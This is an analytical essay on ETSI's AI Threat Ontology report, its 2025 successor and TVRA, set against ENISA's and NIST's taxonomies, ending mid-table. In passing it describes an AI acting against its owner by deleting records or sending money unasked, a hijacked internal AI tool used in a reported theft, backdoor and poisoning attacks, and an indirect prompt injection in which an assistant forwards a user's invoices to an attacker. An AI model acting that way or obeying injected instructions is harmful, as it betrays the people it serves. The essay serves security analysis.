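# ETSI GR SAI 001: the AI Threat Ontology report

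## What the report is and where it came from

ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology* (GR SAI 001, 2022) is a 34-page report on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). It aims to define AI threats and distinguish them from other threats. It covers AI that attackers target, AI that attackers use and AI that defenders use. ETSI published a successor, *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050), in March 2025.

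ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is an independent non-profit body based in Sophia Antipolis in southern France. It writes technical standards for networks, devices and computing, and is one of three organisations the European Union officially recognises as makers of European standards. ETSI (2026) counts more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, research institutions and governments.

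The letters GR stand for "group report", a type of document with less authority than an ETSI standard. Group reports come from Industry Specification Groups, each made up of ETSI members working on one subject. According to the disclaimer on the title page, the report represents the views of the members who took part, which are not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. The report also imposes no requirements. ETSI expresses requirements with the word "shall", which is not in the list of permitted verbs at the front of the report.

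A technical specification (TS) may contain "shall", so a company can claim to conform to one and somebody else can check the claim. It remains voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. ETSI's technical committees normally work towards consensus, but a European Standard (EN) also goes through a national vote, according to TR 104 065 (ETSI, 2025), a technical report that maps ETSI's work to the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies must then adopt the text. ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025 and gave those bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The Estonian edition (EVS, 2025) took effect on 31 December 2025.

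### From a specification group to a committee

ETSI announced its group on Securing Artificial Intelligence on 1 October 2019. The founding members included BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei Technologies, Telefónica and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). ETSI (2019) was concerned that autonomous machines might make decisions against the people relying on them, whether by design or through somebody's malice, and wanted to reassess the usual cycle of risk analysis and countermeasures with such machines in mind. It also saw a more basic problem, that there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI", or of how anyone might create, host and spread one.

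The group took on three aims:

- securing AI from attack, where AI is a component that needs defending;
- mitigating against AI, where AI is itself the problem or makes a conventional attack stronger;
- using AI to improve defences against attacks of any other kind.

The committee's current page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, still lists all three of these, along with a later one on the societal aspects of security and safety.

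The original plan began with three documents. The AI Threat Ontology would define an AI threat, explain how it might differ from threats to traditional systems, and align the terms used in different industries. A Problem Statement would rank the potential threats and recommend actions. A report on the data supply chain would cover where developers get their training data and how to protect its integrity. By the time ETSI (2020) announced the group's first chair, from BT, and vice chairs from the NCSC and Huawei, the plan also included a report on mitigation and work on security testing.

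The AI Threat Ontology was the last of the original three reports to appear. ETSI's *Problem Statement* (2020) came out in December 2020 and ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) in August 2021, five months before the ontology. The ontology was meant to align everyone's terms, but it refers the reader to the Problem Statement for definitions, including the definition of AI. The Problem Statement defines AI as the ability of a system to handle representations and procedures so as to perform tasks that people would consider intelligent if a human performed them. This order of publication makes the ontology more a tidying-up of words already in use than the foundation ETSI had advertised, though it doesn't discredit the report. In February 2023, after the ontology was published, ETSI (2023) still called both the boundaries of AI and the meaning of "secure" uncertain.

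On 17 October 2023 ETSI announced that the group would become a permanent technical committee. ETSI (2023) explained that it made the change because its rules bar specification groups from work that the European Commission has formally requested, and the AI Act was likely to lead to such requests. The committee first met on 4 December 2023 and elected Scott Cadzow as its chair. According to ETSI (2023), it also adopted a new work item to extend the ontology into "a wider discussion of terminology" and align it with the terms used by partner standards bodies.

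AI Standards Hub's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a British catalogue entry, still gives the scope of that work item. It begins by stating that there is currently no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI, as ETSI had written in 2019, before the report existed. Someone may simply have copied the old text, so the entry is weak evidence of what the committee thought of the 2022 report, but it does not indicate that the problem had been resolved.

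The work item produced the 2025 specification. ETSI describes it as updating and extending the report, although at 28 pages it is six pages shorter, largely because it omits the chapter on risk. Much of the remaining text is the same, with some changes to the class model. The additions include seven definitions of its own and a formal dependence on ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, and on ETSI's older method of risk analysis. Two substantive sentences now use the word "shall", and both set requirements for the person drawing up a threat model, not for AI systems. One requires the analyst to consider AI at each point of the older method's account of an attack, and the other specifies how to model an AI agent that attacks.

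ETSI also kept the scope as narrow as before. Both versions mainly cover "weak" AI, meaning software that performs specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks, on the grounds that anything like independent sentience is probably decades away. That was a reasonable limit when the group began, but by 2025 it left a gap between ETSI's definitions of narrow and general AI. A general-purpose model that writes code, translates and answers medical questions is too broad for narrow AI, defined as intelligence applied "to only one context". It also need not match a human at every intellectual task, which is how ETSI defines general AI. Two months after the specification, ETSI itself was using the AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" for such systems.

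### Assets, threats and vulnerabilities

The report takes its security vocabulary from ETSI TS 102 165-1, which describes a general method called Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA). The words are familiar, but ETSI uses some of them more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

In ETSI's definition, a *threat* is the potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or an organisation, and it consists of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. Suppose a dishonest assistant at a bakery could steal the day's takings from a drawer. The takings are the *asset*, because they have value and need protection. The assistant is the *threat agent*, and stealing the takings is the adverse action. If the drawer's lock can be opened with a bent hairpin, that is a *weakness*. The threat exists even when the assistant takes nothing, because a threat is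 only a potential cause. If the money does disappear, ETSI calls the event an unwanted incident.

ETSI defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness combined with one or more threats that can exploit it. A bad lock on a baker's drawer is only a weakness if the drawer is always empty, because there is no asset and therefore no threat. It becomes a vulnerability when the baker starts keeping money in the drawer and someone who might steal it can reach it. A *countermeasure* is anything the baker adds or changes to protect the money, such as a better lock or a daily trip to the bank.

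Under the report's definitions, a vulnerability requires a threat, and a threat requires an agent. To turn a list of a system's flaws into a list of its vulnerabilities, someone therefore has to specify who would exploit each flaw and what they would do to which asset.

### From a tree of threats to an ontology

The older method also supplies a classification of threats, which ETSI draws as a tree. "Threat" stands at the top. Below it are four broad kinds:

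- interception, such as reading somebody else's messages;
- manipulation;
- repudiation, which means falsely denying that one sent or did something;
- denial of service, which means making a system unavailable.

A further level holds narrower kinds of threat: masquerade (posing as an authorised person), unauthorised access, forgery, corruption of information and loss of information. Every line in the tree means "is a", so forgery is a manipulation, and a manipulation is a threat.

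This kind of classification is a *taxonomy*. ETSI places two machine learning problems in the tree. It classifies data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the data from which a model learns, as corruption of information, and incomplete data as loss of information. Data poisoning fits well. Incomplete data fits less well, because ETSI's definition of a threat requires an agent and an adverse action, and a data set can be incomplete without anyone having done anything to it. In 2025 ETSI added a note that the route of attack here may be quite different in an AI system, but it kept the classification.

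ETSI wants more than a tree because "is a" relationships can't express everything a security analyst needs to describe, such as composite attacks. An attacker who wants to pose as an authorised user may first have to intercept that user's data, and an attacker who wants to corrupt data may first have to pose as an authorised user. Interception, masquerade and corruption each have their own place in the tree, but the tree can't show that one comes before another or makes it possible. ETSI also mentions side-channel attacks, in which the attacker learns a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or power use.

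The other case is trust, which is often one-way. ETSI writes that a pupil is expected to trust a teacher, but the teacher is not expected to trust the child. A tree that sorts people into pupils and teachers records what each person is but not what either may expect of the other. This omission matters in security because an attacker gains far more by posing as the trusted party than as the trusting one.

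ETSI proposes a richer structure called an *ontology*, which in information science means a set of classes, their properties and the relationships between them. ETSI gives the example of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), which belongs to the class "threat" and the subclass "denial of service", and has file encryption as an attribute. Relationships are written as short sentences with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "a threat agent enacts a threat". ETSI calls these relationships bidirectional because they can also be read in reverse, as "a threat is enacted by a threat agent", and asymmetric because the two directions have different meanings.

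Relationships can also cross from one classification to another. ETSI's example is the potato, which belongs both in an ontology of tubers and nightshades and in one of foodstuffs. Someone who knows only the botany can work out that potatoes are related to tomatoes, but not that they are used in poutine. ETSI concedes that most ontologies are incomplete in this way, covering their own domain but missing the links to others.

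The argument against a plain tree seems sound to me on its own terms, but taxonomies and ontologies differ less than they first appear to.

For comparison, ETSI cites the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which it calls an "extended taxonomy". That catalogue has one entry type for composites, where two or more weaknesses must all be present, and another for chains that link weaknesses from different classes. Composite problems evidently don't need a full ontology, so one-sided trust is a better argument for one.

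### What became of the report

EN 304 223 has the highest formal standing of ETSI's documents on AI security, and it cites neither the report nor the 2025 specification. Only two of its 25 references are to ETSI texts, a guide to implementation and a method for assessing conformity. Where ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, it refers them to ten other sources. These include publications by NIST, the American standards institute, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as well as collections of AI security material by the American research organisation MITRE and the software security community OWASP. The standard gives its own definitions of "data poisoning", "model inversion" and "threat modelling", but has no entry for "threat", "threat agent", "asset" or "vulnerability", which are terms that the ontology relates to one another.

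The standard's origins may explain the omission. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, traces it to the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security and to guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, all of which came from outside ETSI's ontology work. Even so, the NCSC was a founding member of the group that listed a shared threat vocabulary first in its plan.

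ETSI's companion guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), lists the 2025 specification as number 135 among its informative references, which ETSI describes as potentially useful but not required for conformance. Readers who start from the European Standard can therefore find the ontology through the guide's bibliography.

TR 104 065, the AI Act mapping, lists both versions and identifies the 2025 specification as an update to the report. In it, ETSI suggests that its general-purpose documents, including the ontology, may help meet Article 4 on AI literacy, which concerns whether the people who provide and deploy AI understand it well enough. For Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, ETSI names other documents, including the reports on mitigation and hardware. In this mapping, then, ETSI recommends the ontology as something to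 learn from, a modest but probably realistic role for a text about threats.

There is no sign of a version later than the 2025 specification, which is the current text. The AI Standards Hub entry, last updated on 2 March 2026, lists nothing after publication in March 2025, and the newest documents on the committee's page are about computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI. The 2022 report is still the place to read ETSI's chapter on AI and risk.

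## How the report models AI as target, attacker and defence

ETSI builds its ontology from classes, attributes and relationships. In one example, a device belongs to the class "network object" and the sub-type "router", has the name "Router-1", and by definition has at least one Ethernet port.

ETSI takes its security classes from a TVRA diagram, which both versions of the report reproduce. In it, a system is a collection of assets, each of which may have weaknesses. A threat agent enacts a threat, which may lead to an unwanted incident if it exploits a weakness. A countermeasure protects the asset.

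ETSI takes the subject-predicate-object form of these relationships from the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard language for describing things on the web. In that form the central relationship in the model is:

`ThreatAgent Enacts Threat`

The same fact in reverse is `Threat is enacted by ThreatAgent`. RDF also has a predicate, `rdf:type`, for stating that an individual belongs to a class. For example, `Router-1 rdf:type Router` means that the device Router-1 is a router.

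Both versions also offer a mathematical form of an ontology, "for illustrative purposes":

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

In ETSI's equation, Y is the domain that the ontology should explain, each X is a concept, each β represents that concept's relationship to Y, and µ covers the concepts nobody has identified yet. This is the linear regression equation, which suits an ontology badly because a coefficient can express how strongly two quantities are related, but not that one thing enacts, protects or modifies another. The equation also relates each concept only to Y, whereas the class model depends on relationships between concepts. ETSI assigns no values to the terms and does not use the equation again.

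### Four places for AI

In the report's chapter on risk, ETSI lists four places that AI can take in the TVRA diagram:

- an asset, as a designed-in part of the system;
- a threat agent, acting in place of a human attacker;
- a countermeasure that protects other assets;
- a threat against known weaknesses.

The 2025 specification omits this list and the rest of the risk chapter. The list is still in an annex to the current edition of the method, ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025). That edition came out a month before the specification, which treats it as necessary reading.

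What a machine learning system has learned is an asset in its own right, whereas a programmer's knowledge shapes the code of a conventional program without being a separate part of it. An analyst therefore has to list the trained model and the data sets as things to protect. The same applies to AI countermeasures, because ETSI describes a countermeasure as a specialised kind of asset. An AI spam filter, for example, protects a mailbox but also needs protection itself.

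AI as a threat is harder to interpret. A threat consists of an agent, an asset and an adverse action, and one piece of software can hardly be all three. The most sensible reading is that a human attacker uses AI as a means of attack. However, TVRA does not clearly separate the attacker from the means. ETSI defines a threat agent as an entity that can act adversely on an asset, but adds in a later note that it uses the term for "a specific means to enact a threat". If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program, the threat agent would be the fraudster under the definition but the program under the note.

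### Three attacks written as statements

The table below applies the model to three attacks. In the first, a dishonest supplier poisons the data on which a bank trains its fraud detector. In the second, a real case that ETSI cites, attackers used voice-mimicking software to persuade an employee of an energy company to make a fraudulent transfer of $240,000. In the third, also based on an ETSI example, an attacker uses generative adversarial networks (models trained in competition with each other) to disguise ransomware from an AI-based detector.

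| Attack on AI | Attack using AI | AI attacking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier `type` ThreatAgent | VoiceCloner `type` ThreatAgent | Disguiser `type` ThreatAgent |
| Supplier `enacts` DataPoisoning | VoiceCloner `enacts` Impersonation | Disguiser `enacts` Evasion |
| TrainingData `type` Asset | Employee `type` Asset | Detector `type` Countermeasure |
| DataPoisoning `modifies` TrainingData | Employee `may have` TrustInKnownVoices | Detector `may have` BlindSpot |
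| | Impersonation `exploits` TrustInKnownVoices | Evasion `exploits` BlindSpot |

The employee counts as an asset because TVRA recognises human assets as well as physical and logical ones. The predicates are ETSI's own verbs, and the same few cover all three attacks, including AI attacking AI. ETSI considered that kind of attack from the start, and its 2019 announcement refers to threats to AI systems from "other AIs".

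But the statements don't record that the voice cloner is an AI and the supplier is not. A human reader can guess this from the names, but a computer can't, so the model needs something more to distinguish AI threats from other threats.

### Observation and adaptation

ETSI says the significant difference between an AI attacker and a plain threat agent is "learning and reactivity". An AI attacker can observe the effect of its attack and change the attack accordingly. The data it gathers, processes and learns from may concern how often its attacks succeed, how the defender counters them, or how the target system works as a whole. For example, malware that detects which password guesses trigger an alarm and then slows down to avoid it fits ETSI's description, while malware that tries one password list and stops is a plain threat agent.

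The report therefore adds observation as a property of the AI threat agent. It gives AI countermeasures the same property, because a defence can also watch an attack and adjust. The report keeps the existing relationship, in which a threat agent enacts a threat. ETSI notes that intelligence won't help an attacker if there is only one way to carry out the attack and the defender can block it every time.

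Observation separates an adaptive attacker from a fixed script and helps describe how dangerous an attacker may be, but it is not a reliable test of whether a threat is an AI threat. People observe and adapt too, as a burglar does when he finds the door locked and tries the window. Some attacks that use AI also involve no observation. For example, a criminal can send the same faked recording to a thousand companies without the software learning anything from their replies.

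### From instance to specialisation

In 2022 ETSI called an AI threat agent an "instance" of a threat agent, and in 2025 it changed the word to "specialisation". The difference is easy to miss in English because we say both that Fido is a dog and that a poodle is a dog. Fido is an instance, a single individual in the class of dogs, while "poodle" is a specialisation, a narrower class with many individuals of its own.

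The 2025 wording corrects the ontology by making "AI threat agent" a specialisation of "threat agent" instead of an instance. An instance would be one more attacker alongside the dishonest supplier. That can't be what ETSI wanted, since there are many AI attackers and the report gives them a property in common. A specialisation is a narrower class, so whatever holds for all threat agents also holds for AI threat agents, and the class can add features that other threat agents lack. However, the section on attacks with AI still has the heading "Attacks as instance of threat agent".

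A new diagram in the 2025 specification shows the AI threat agent's added features: three methods (Observe, React and Learn) and an attribute, its data model. In programming, a method is an action that members of a class can perform. RDF has properties but no methods, so an analyst must decide how to translate these features before writing them as RDF statements.

The specification also makes the change a requirement. Analysts "shall" model an AI agent "in adversarial mode" as a specialisation of the threat agent. The matching sentence about AI countermeasures describes the same treatment without "shall", so only the rule for attacking AI is binding.

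An analyst who follows the rule needs two statements to describe the voice cloner:

`AIThreatAgent rdfs:subClassOf ThreatAgent`

`VoiceCloner rdf:type AIThreatAgent`

The first makes AI threat agents a subclass of threat agents, and the second puts the voice cloner among them. Together they let software infer that the voice cloner is a threat agent, and they record that it is an AI. But the specification's table of RDF constructs lacks `rdfs:subClassOf`, which the new requirement needs. As in 2022, the table covers only declaring a class, declaring a property and assigning an individual to a class, though ETSI has corrected a misspelling of "Property" in it. The omission is easy to repair because the subclass relation is a standard part of the language, but it suggests that ETSI changed the wording without writing the model out in RDF.

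### An ontology on paper

ETSI does not appear to have published a machine-readable version of the ontology. Neither document names a file that a reader could load into software, although TVRA comes with a spreadsheet that calculates risk. In 2022 ETSI wrote that it did not intend to rewrite the older TVRA method in ontological form, but "strongly recommended" that somebody do so. The 2025 specification omits this recommendation, and the 2025 edition of TVRA still presents the model as diagrams and prose.

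A machine-readable version of the ontology would let an analyst search for assets that have no countermeasure and a weakness that an AI attacker could exploit. It would also reveal gaps such as the missing subclass relation, because the software would not draw the expected conclusions.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have done this kind of work for the EU's AI Act. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe two linked ontologies, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). Both are free to download and are written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which builds on RDF and which ETSI also mentions. AIRO holds the general concepts, with 56 classes and 61 kinds of relationship. VAIR adds 402 narrower classes under these concepts, arranged with the subclass relation that ETSI's table lacks.

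The researchers separated the general concepts from the narrower ones because the general concepts stayed stable through seven versions of the AI Act while the narrower ones kept changing. They wrote questions that had to be answerable from the ontologies, ran automated checks for common design mistakes, and then modelled three systems: an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's facial identity check for drivers, and a Spanish government system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. They left out reverse relationships to avoid redundancy. ETSI expects an ontology to state relationships in both directions, but software can infer the reverse of a statement if someone declares the two predicates to be inverses.

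AIRO aims to document risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it treats a threat as one kind of risk source. Golpayegani and colleagues take eight of its concepts, including "threat" and "vulnerability" but not "threat agent", from an ISO vocabulary of risk management. ETSI's model puts the attacker at the centre, which makes it better suited to security, so AIRO could not simply replace it. AIRO and VAIR show that a small team could have turned ETSI's model into something a computer can use.

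### The missing definition

The report's scope clause says the document will define what an AI threat is and how to distinguish it from any non-AI threat. The clause on terms has no such definition, and in 2022 ETSI listed no terms of its own there. The scope clause of the 2025 specification says the same and adds that the document defines terms such as "threat", "threat agent" and "asset". The seven entries in that specification's clause on terms are for artificial intelligence, three grades of it (narrow, general and super), cognition, predicate and reasoning. The running text defines "threat" but not "AI threat".

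Readers must therefore work out the definition of an AI threat themselves. Given the three parts of a threat, the natural definition is a threat in which AI is the agent, the asset or the means of the action. The definition doesn't need to mention AI used as a countermeasure. A company's use of an AI virus scanner does not by itself make every virus an AI threat. If an attacker tries to fool or disable the scanner, it becomes an asset under attack, which the definition already covers.

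In the report's closing clause, ETSI concludes that AI has no characteristics unique to the artificial nature of the intelligence. Instead, AI extends familiar abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning, to things that are not alive. If so, it is hard to see how the report can distinguish AI threats from other threats, as ETSI promises. ETSI removed the clause in 2025 but left the promise in the report.

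The best defence of ETSI is that the two claims are compatible, because AI threats are ordinary threats with AI in at least one role. The law needs no new idea of theft to cover horse theft, but we can still tell it from other theft by what the thief took. Similarly, an analyst can identify an AI threat by checking who acts, on what and by what means. Security teams can therefore keep the method they already know and look for AI in each part of it.

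The assembled definition has two drawbacks. It is so broad that a burglar who steals a laptop with a trained model on it has enacted an AI threat, even if the burglar only wanted the laptop. It also depends on ETSI's definition of AI, which rests on what people would consider intelligent if a human did it. As more software includes some AI, the label "AI threat" will become less informative to analysts, though the role the AI plays will remain informative.

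A more serious gap is that ETSI's class model has special classes for AI attackers and AI countermeasures but none for AI assets, where its evidence that AI is different is strongest. ETSI describes several ways in which AI assets are unusual. The same input may not produce one testable output, so small variations can hide tampering, and it is very hard to remove the effect of poisoned data without retraining the model. The class model includes none of these properties.

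### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), they prepared for months, staged fake job interviews, tampered with a developer tool and compromised Binance's internal AI tools. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, reports that a compromised employee computer and an internal AI tool made the theft possible. The case is hard to classify because Binance's AI was first a target and then a means of attack.

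ETSI's model can express this in two steps:

- Thieves `enact` ToolHijacking, and AITool `type` Asset.
- AITool `enacts` Theft, and AITool `type` ThreatAgent.

The AI tool belongs to two classes, which RDF allows unless someone declares that they can't overlap. ETSI doesn't declare this, and in TVRA threat agents are also assets. TVRA also distinguishes the threat source, who wants the attack and benefits from it, from the threat actor, who carries it out. ETSI notes that a source may recruit, influence or coerce an actor, and that an AI can take the actor's place. A hijacked AI tool fits this description of a threat actor.

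One could object that the tool was only an instrument, not an agent. ETSI does not explain what "adversarial mode" means, so it is unclear whether a tool that only follows a thief's instructions must count as an AI threat agent under the 2025 rule. The public accounts establish that the tool played a part, but not that it observed, reacted or learned. The later TVRA note would include the tool anyway, because it treats the means of attack as a threat agent.

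A bigger problem is that the statements record the tool as both an asset and an agent, but don't record that the hijacking came first and made the theft possible. ETSI used this kind of composite attack to argue that a simple tree of threats was not enough, yet neither version has a predicate that connects one threat to the next. ETSI does use "is enabled by" elsewhere, to say that machine learning relies on statistics. An analyst could borrow it and write `Theft is enabled by ToolHijacking`.

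Classifying the tool as both an asset and a potential threat agent is useful because each role calls for a different defence. Binance should make the tool harder to hijack and limit what it can do once somebody has hijacked it. TVRA already recommends least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers after the theft. The 2025 specification requires analysts to consider AI in both offensive and defensive contexts, so someone who followed it should have asked before the theft what an attacker could do with Binance's own tool.

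### When a deployed AI acts against its owner

Human thieves were behind the Binance tool, but a deployed AI might also act against its owner without an outside attacker, for example by deleting records it was supposed to maintain or sending money where nobody asked it to. This possibility was one of the concerns that led ETSI to found its group in 2019.

The ontology hardly develops the idea of AI as an adversary. ETSI places such an AI inside the attacker's system rather than the victim's. Both versions of the report cover only weak AI, because ETSI considers general intelligence unlikely and independent sentience decades away.

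That reason does not support the restriction. To harm its owner, an AI needs access to something valuable and a way of choosing actions that its owner did not foresee. A narrow trading program can have both without being sentient or generally intelligent. ETSI treated the question as one about the distant future, and so set aside a problem that was already within its founding aims.

Under the report's class model, an analyst could classify a company's AI assistant as both an asset and an AI threat agent. The model defines a threat agent as any entity that can adversely act on an asset, and the entity need not be malicious, conscious or working for an outsider. The statements describing the assistant would be much like those for Binance, but without the thieves.

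In a note in the 2025 edition of TVRA, ETSI goes slightly further than the ontology and allows that an AI may be both the threat source and the threat actor. The wording is awkward because ETSI defines a source as a person or organisation that desires a breach and benefits from it, and it is unclear what desire or benefit would mean for a faulty assistant. In a one-paragraph annex, ETSI advises the analyst to assess how likely an AI system is to change its behaviour over time and how that would affect risk. This is sound advice, but it does not explain how to tell an adverse action from a mistake. AIRO has separate classes for hazards and threats, so an analyst could record harm that no attacker intended as a hazard.

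## How its list of attacks compares with ENISA's and NIST's

ETSI sorts attacks on AI systems by whether the attacker wants to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

"Do" means *evasion*. The attacker can choose the model's input but can't change the model itself, and designs an input that causes an incorrect output. For example, a malware author might alter a program file so that a security product based on machine learning classifies it as harmless.

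"Learn" means *poisoning*, in which the attacker controls the training data, the model or both. Some attackers only want the model to perform badly, which ETSI compares to denial of service. Others plant a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, so the model's owner may not notice it. ETSI added notes in 2025 saying that poisoning often steers a system towards an answer that suits the attacker and can introduce bias where the original data had none.

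"Reveal" means extracting information about the model or its training data. An attacker may steal the model, reconstruct training examples (*model inversion*), or find out whether the training data included a particular example. This can ruin a company whose business depends on a well-trained model and expose the people whose personal data went into it.

ETSI also explains how one of these attacks can set up another. A backdoor gives an attacker a reliable way to carry out evasion later, and an attacker who has stolen a copy of a model, or a close imitation of it, can use it to plan evasion or poisoning.

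### Stages and people

An attack can begin before anyone uses the model. While developers collect and prepare data, an attacker can change the examples, their labels or their order, or add new examples. The model then learns from the corrupted data. An attacker can also tamper with the training code or, in reinforcement learning (where software learns by trial and error), with the environment in which the software practises.

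Developers often adapt someone else's trained model using their own data. ETSI warns that this may not remove the effects of poisoning, so one poisoned model can affect many systems. Developers should therefore check where their models, data and software come from.

The model can do no harm until somebody deploys it. After that, attackers can try evasion, trigger a backdoor, or query the model to extract information. If the model keeps learning from its users, attackers can also poison it.

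ETSI also lists five classes of people and organisations around a machine learning system, using a face recognition login as its example:

- data owners, such as the organisation that installs the login system;
- system and model providers, such as the software vendor;
- training data providers, such as a firm that labels photographs of faces;
- consumers, such as the employees who log in;
- outsiders, meaning anyone who can influence the system's inputs, such as a visitor.

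One person can belong to several classes. For example, an employee whose photographs help train the system is both a consumer and a training data provider. The name "outsiders" is misleading because ETSI's examples include insider threats.

ETSI does not connect these classes to its three kinds of attack, but an analyst can easily do so. For example, the labelling firm is well placed to poison the system, while a visitor standing in front of the camera is largely limited to evasion.

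### Attacks on trust

ETSI also describes an attack on AI called "reputational compromise", which aims to make people stop trusting the technology. For example, an attacker might flood a security analyst with false alarms until the analyst ignores the AI's warnings. ETSI classes this as an attack on availability, which makes sense because ignored warnings are no more useful than warnings that never arrive. It considers AI especially vulnerable because users often find a model's reasoning hard to follow.

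People can also trust a model too much. ETSI gives the example of an AI antivirus program that recognises only the malware families in its training data, although its user assumes it will also catch new ones. ETSI calls this overconfidence a potential threat, but it does not meet ETSI's own definition of a threat because it involves no attack.

### Attacks using AI

"Do, learn or reveal" applies only to attacks on AI. For attacks that use AI, ETSI gives examples instead of categories. Attackers can use AI to search social media for targets, write personalised phishing messages (which trick people into giving away money or passwords), get those messages past filters, and fake biometric data such as a face or voice. ETSI expects AI to appeal particularly to criminals who attack indiscriminately, because they can accept a lower success rate if they reach many more victims.

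The most concrete example is the $240,000 cloned-voice fraud. ETSI describes it in one sentence, with no date, company name or source, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence of how common such frauds are. In ETSI's older threat tree, the fraud falls under masquerade, because the caller posed as someone else.

In this case, AI made an old kind of fraud easier. This fits ETSI's view that attackers want speed, scale and automation from AI, as other organisations do. ETSI adds that a determined attacker may still do the work by hand if the AI fails. A skilled human mimic could have attempted the same fraud, and the company could have defended itself in the same way, for example by calling back on a known number before paying.

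### ENISA's landscape

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), published 13 months before the ETSI report, lists 74 threats to AI systems in eight categories adapted from ENISA's general classification of cyber threats. Three categories normally involve an attacker: nefarious activity and abuse, eavesdropping and hijacking, and physical attacks. The other five, which don't require an attacker, are unintentional damage, failures and malfunctions, outages, disasters and legal threats.

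ENISA includes accidents because it started from the assets that need protection, asked how each might fail, and listed the causes. ETSI's definition of a threat requires an agent, so a flood in a data centre is a threat for ENISA but not for ETSI.

ENISA lists wrongly labelled data under nefarious activity, unintentional damage and failures, which helps organisations record the problem before they know its cause. For example, a bank whose fraud detector starts missing frauds can record wrongly labelled data without knowing whether its data supplier cheated or made a mistake.

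ENISA also covers more of the AI lifecycle than ETSI does. It maps threats to 12 stages, from defining the business goal to assessing whether the finished model was worth having. It therefore includes problems that arise before anyone collects data, such as a poor analysis of what the system needs to do. For each threat, ENISA also names the affected assets and says whether the damage is to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This makes its report a better checklist than ETSI's.

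However, some entries in the list overlap. If a supplier poisons a bank's training data, the attack fits "data poisoning", "compromise of data brokers/providers" and possibly "manipulation of labelled data", so two analysts could file it in different places. Other entries describe the attacker rather than a kind of attack, such as "insider threat" (who the attacker is) and "white-box" (how much the attacker knows). The list also includes dependence on a single vendor, which ENISA admits is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

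ENISA's examples are often clearer than ETSI's. To explain backdoors, ENISA imagines an attacker who adds images to the training data of a surveillance system. The images contain a certain pattern and are labelled "policeman". The attacker later walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and the system doesn't raise an alarm.

ETSI lists attacks on reputation, but ENISA has no entry for them. The closest ENISA comes is a remark that groups worried about the dangers of AI might hack a system for publicity.

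### NIST's taxonomy

NIST covers attacks on AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The March 2025 edition came out in the same month as ETSI's 2025 specification. NIST first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter or fraud detector, from generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

For predictive AI, NIST's main classes of attack are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which include model theft. These correspond closely to ETSI's "do, learn or reveal". NIST also has a separate branch for generative AI, which has no equivalent in ETSI's report. It includes supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

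NIST also describes each attack along several dimensions:

- the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a system, corrupt its results or obtain private information;
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to send the model queries;
- the attacker's knowledge, from full access to the model's workings (*white-box*) to none (*black-box*).

Attackers of generative AI can have a further goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it. For example, an attacker might persuade a chatbot to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse.

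NIST describes an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge separately, which avoids a difficulty in ETSI's scheme, where each aim is tied to particular means. Suppose an attacker poisons a model so that it will later leak other people's medical records. This attack belongs under both "learn" and "reveal" in ETSI's scheme. An analyst using NIST's scheme doesn't have to choose between two categories, because the goal is to obtain private information and the capability is control over training data. ENISA's "white-box" entry would also make more sense as a level of knowledge than as a threat.

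NIST's taxonomy does not cover AI as a criminal's tool or as a defence. NIST covers those subjects in its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

These match the three aims ETSI set in 2019. ENISA made almost the same division in 2020, between cybersecurity for AI, AI to support cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI. The one difference is that ENISA counts AI-powered attacks on other AI systems as malicious use, so that category overlaps with cybersecurity for AI. Agreement among three public bodies suggests the division is a natural one. They differ much more over how to sort individual attacks.

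### Four cases in three schemes

The table below places four cases in each scheme. The first is the bank's poisoned training data. In the second, an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone who uses an AI assistant. The assistant reads the email, follows the instructions and forwards the person's invoices to the attacker. The third is the cloned-voice fraud. The fourth adapts an example from the report, in which a model fails to recognise bulldogs because its developers trained it only on long-nosed dogs.

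| Case | ETSI's report | ENISA's landscape | NIST's AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
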